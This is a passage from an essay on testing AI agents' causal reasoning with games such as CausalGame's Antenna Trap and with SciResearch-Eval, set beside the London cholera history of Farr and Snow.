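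A judge can also only mark what the agent writes, so an agent that understood the antenna but submitted a brief report about survival rates would earn little for causal reasoning. Marks can overstate understanding too. In SciGame, some models earned high marks for explanations while their formulas predicted badly, and Opus 5.5 sometimes named the missing physics without correcting for it.

In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the labelling model agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 records, which makes its labels more trustworthy. But this agreement shows only that the labels describe the written reasoning correctly. The model being tested may use a result without mentioning it, or write down a reason that played no part in its choice.

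Chen and colleagues also looked at what agents did, not only what they wrote. In 9.7% of Antenna Trap runs, the agent tried a low level of antenna protection during its tests but submitted a much higher one. This is good evidence that it hadn't recognised what it had found. A less convincing warning sign is that in 74.4% of runs, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part, which they count as insufficient exploration. But an agent with seven parts and ten deployments has good reason to keep some parts fixed, because changing everything at once makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

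### Right answers for poor reasons

Human scientists and engineers also succeed for the wrong reasons. London built a new sewer system in the 1860s largely because officials believed that foul air spread disease. That theory was false, but the sewers helped end cholera in the city by carrying waste away from its drinking water. The planners would have failed a strict rubric for causal understanding.

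Science corrects many such errors over time. Farr accepted that water spread cholera after studying the epidemic of 1866. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that peer review, replication and reputational risk constrain human scientists but not AI agents. This is a reason for concern about an agent working alone, but it also makes the comparison between agents and human scientists uneven. A fairer comparison would give agents similar checks, such as a second agent that repeats the key experiments and looks for other explanations.

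Having poor reasons for a choice matters most when conditions change. An engineer who believed in foul air might have built a sewer that removed the smell but emptied into a river upstream of the city's water supply. Likewise, a player who leaves the antenna unprotected because that worked in trials won't know what to do if the enemy stops searching for signals.

### A game that answers part of the objection

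CausalGame is a game with invented drones and a short list of parts, but it contains the traps that critics say games lack. Selection bias works the same way whether the missing cases are drones or hospital patients, so a test can require realistic inference without a realistic setting. SciResearch-Eval has a more realistic setting, but its difficulty comes from a theory that fits the data and is still wrong, and a game could reproduce that difficulty.

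CausalGame is less realistic in letting the player experiment so easily. The player can change a drone's antenna at any time and count the survivors, which gets around selection bias and hidden confounding even if the player never notices them. Farr couldn't move Londoners uphill to see whether they lived longer. If the game provided only flight records, or very few trial drones, trial and error would be much less useful and the player would have to reason about where the data came from.

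Testers could also ask the player what would happen in a situation it can't try. The forecasts in SciResearch-Eval show that a wrong theory can still predict the result, so the competing explanations have to give different answers to the question. In the Antenna Trap, testers could ask how much antenna protection would matter if the enemy couldn't detect signals, and a program could compute the answer from the game's formulas.

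In the 1850s the physician John Snow found a real case of this kind. Two companies supplied water to houses in the same London streets, one from a polluted stretch of the Thames and the other from further upstream. The first company's customers died of cholera far more often, and altitude couldn't explain the difference because the two companies' customers were neighbours.
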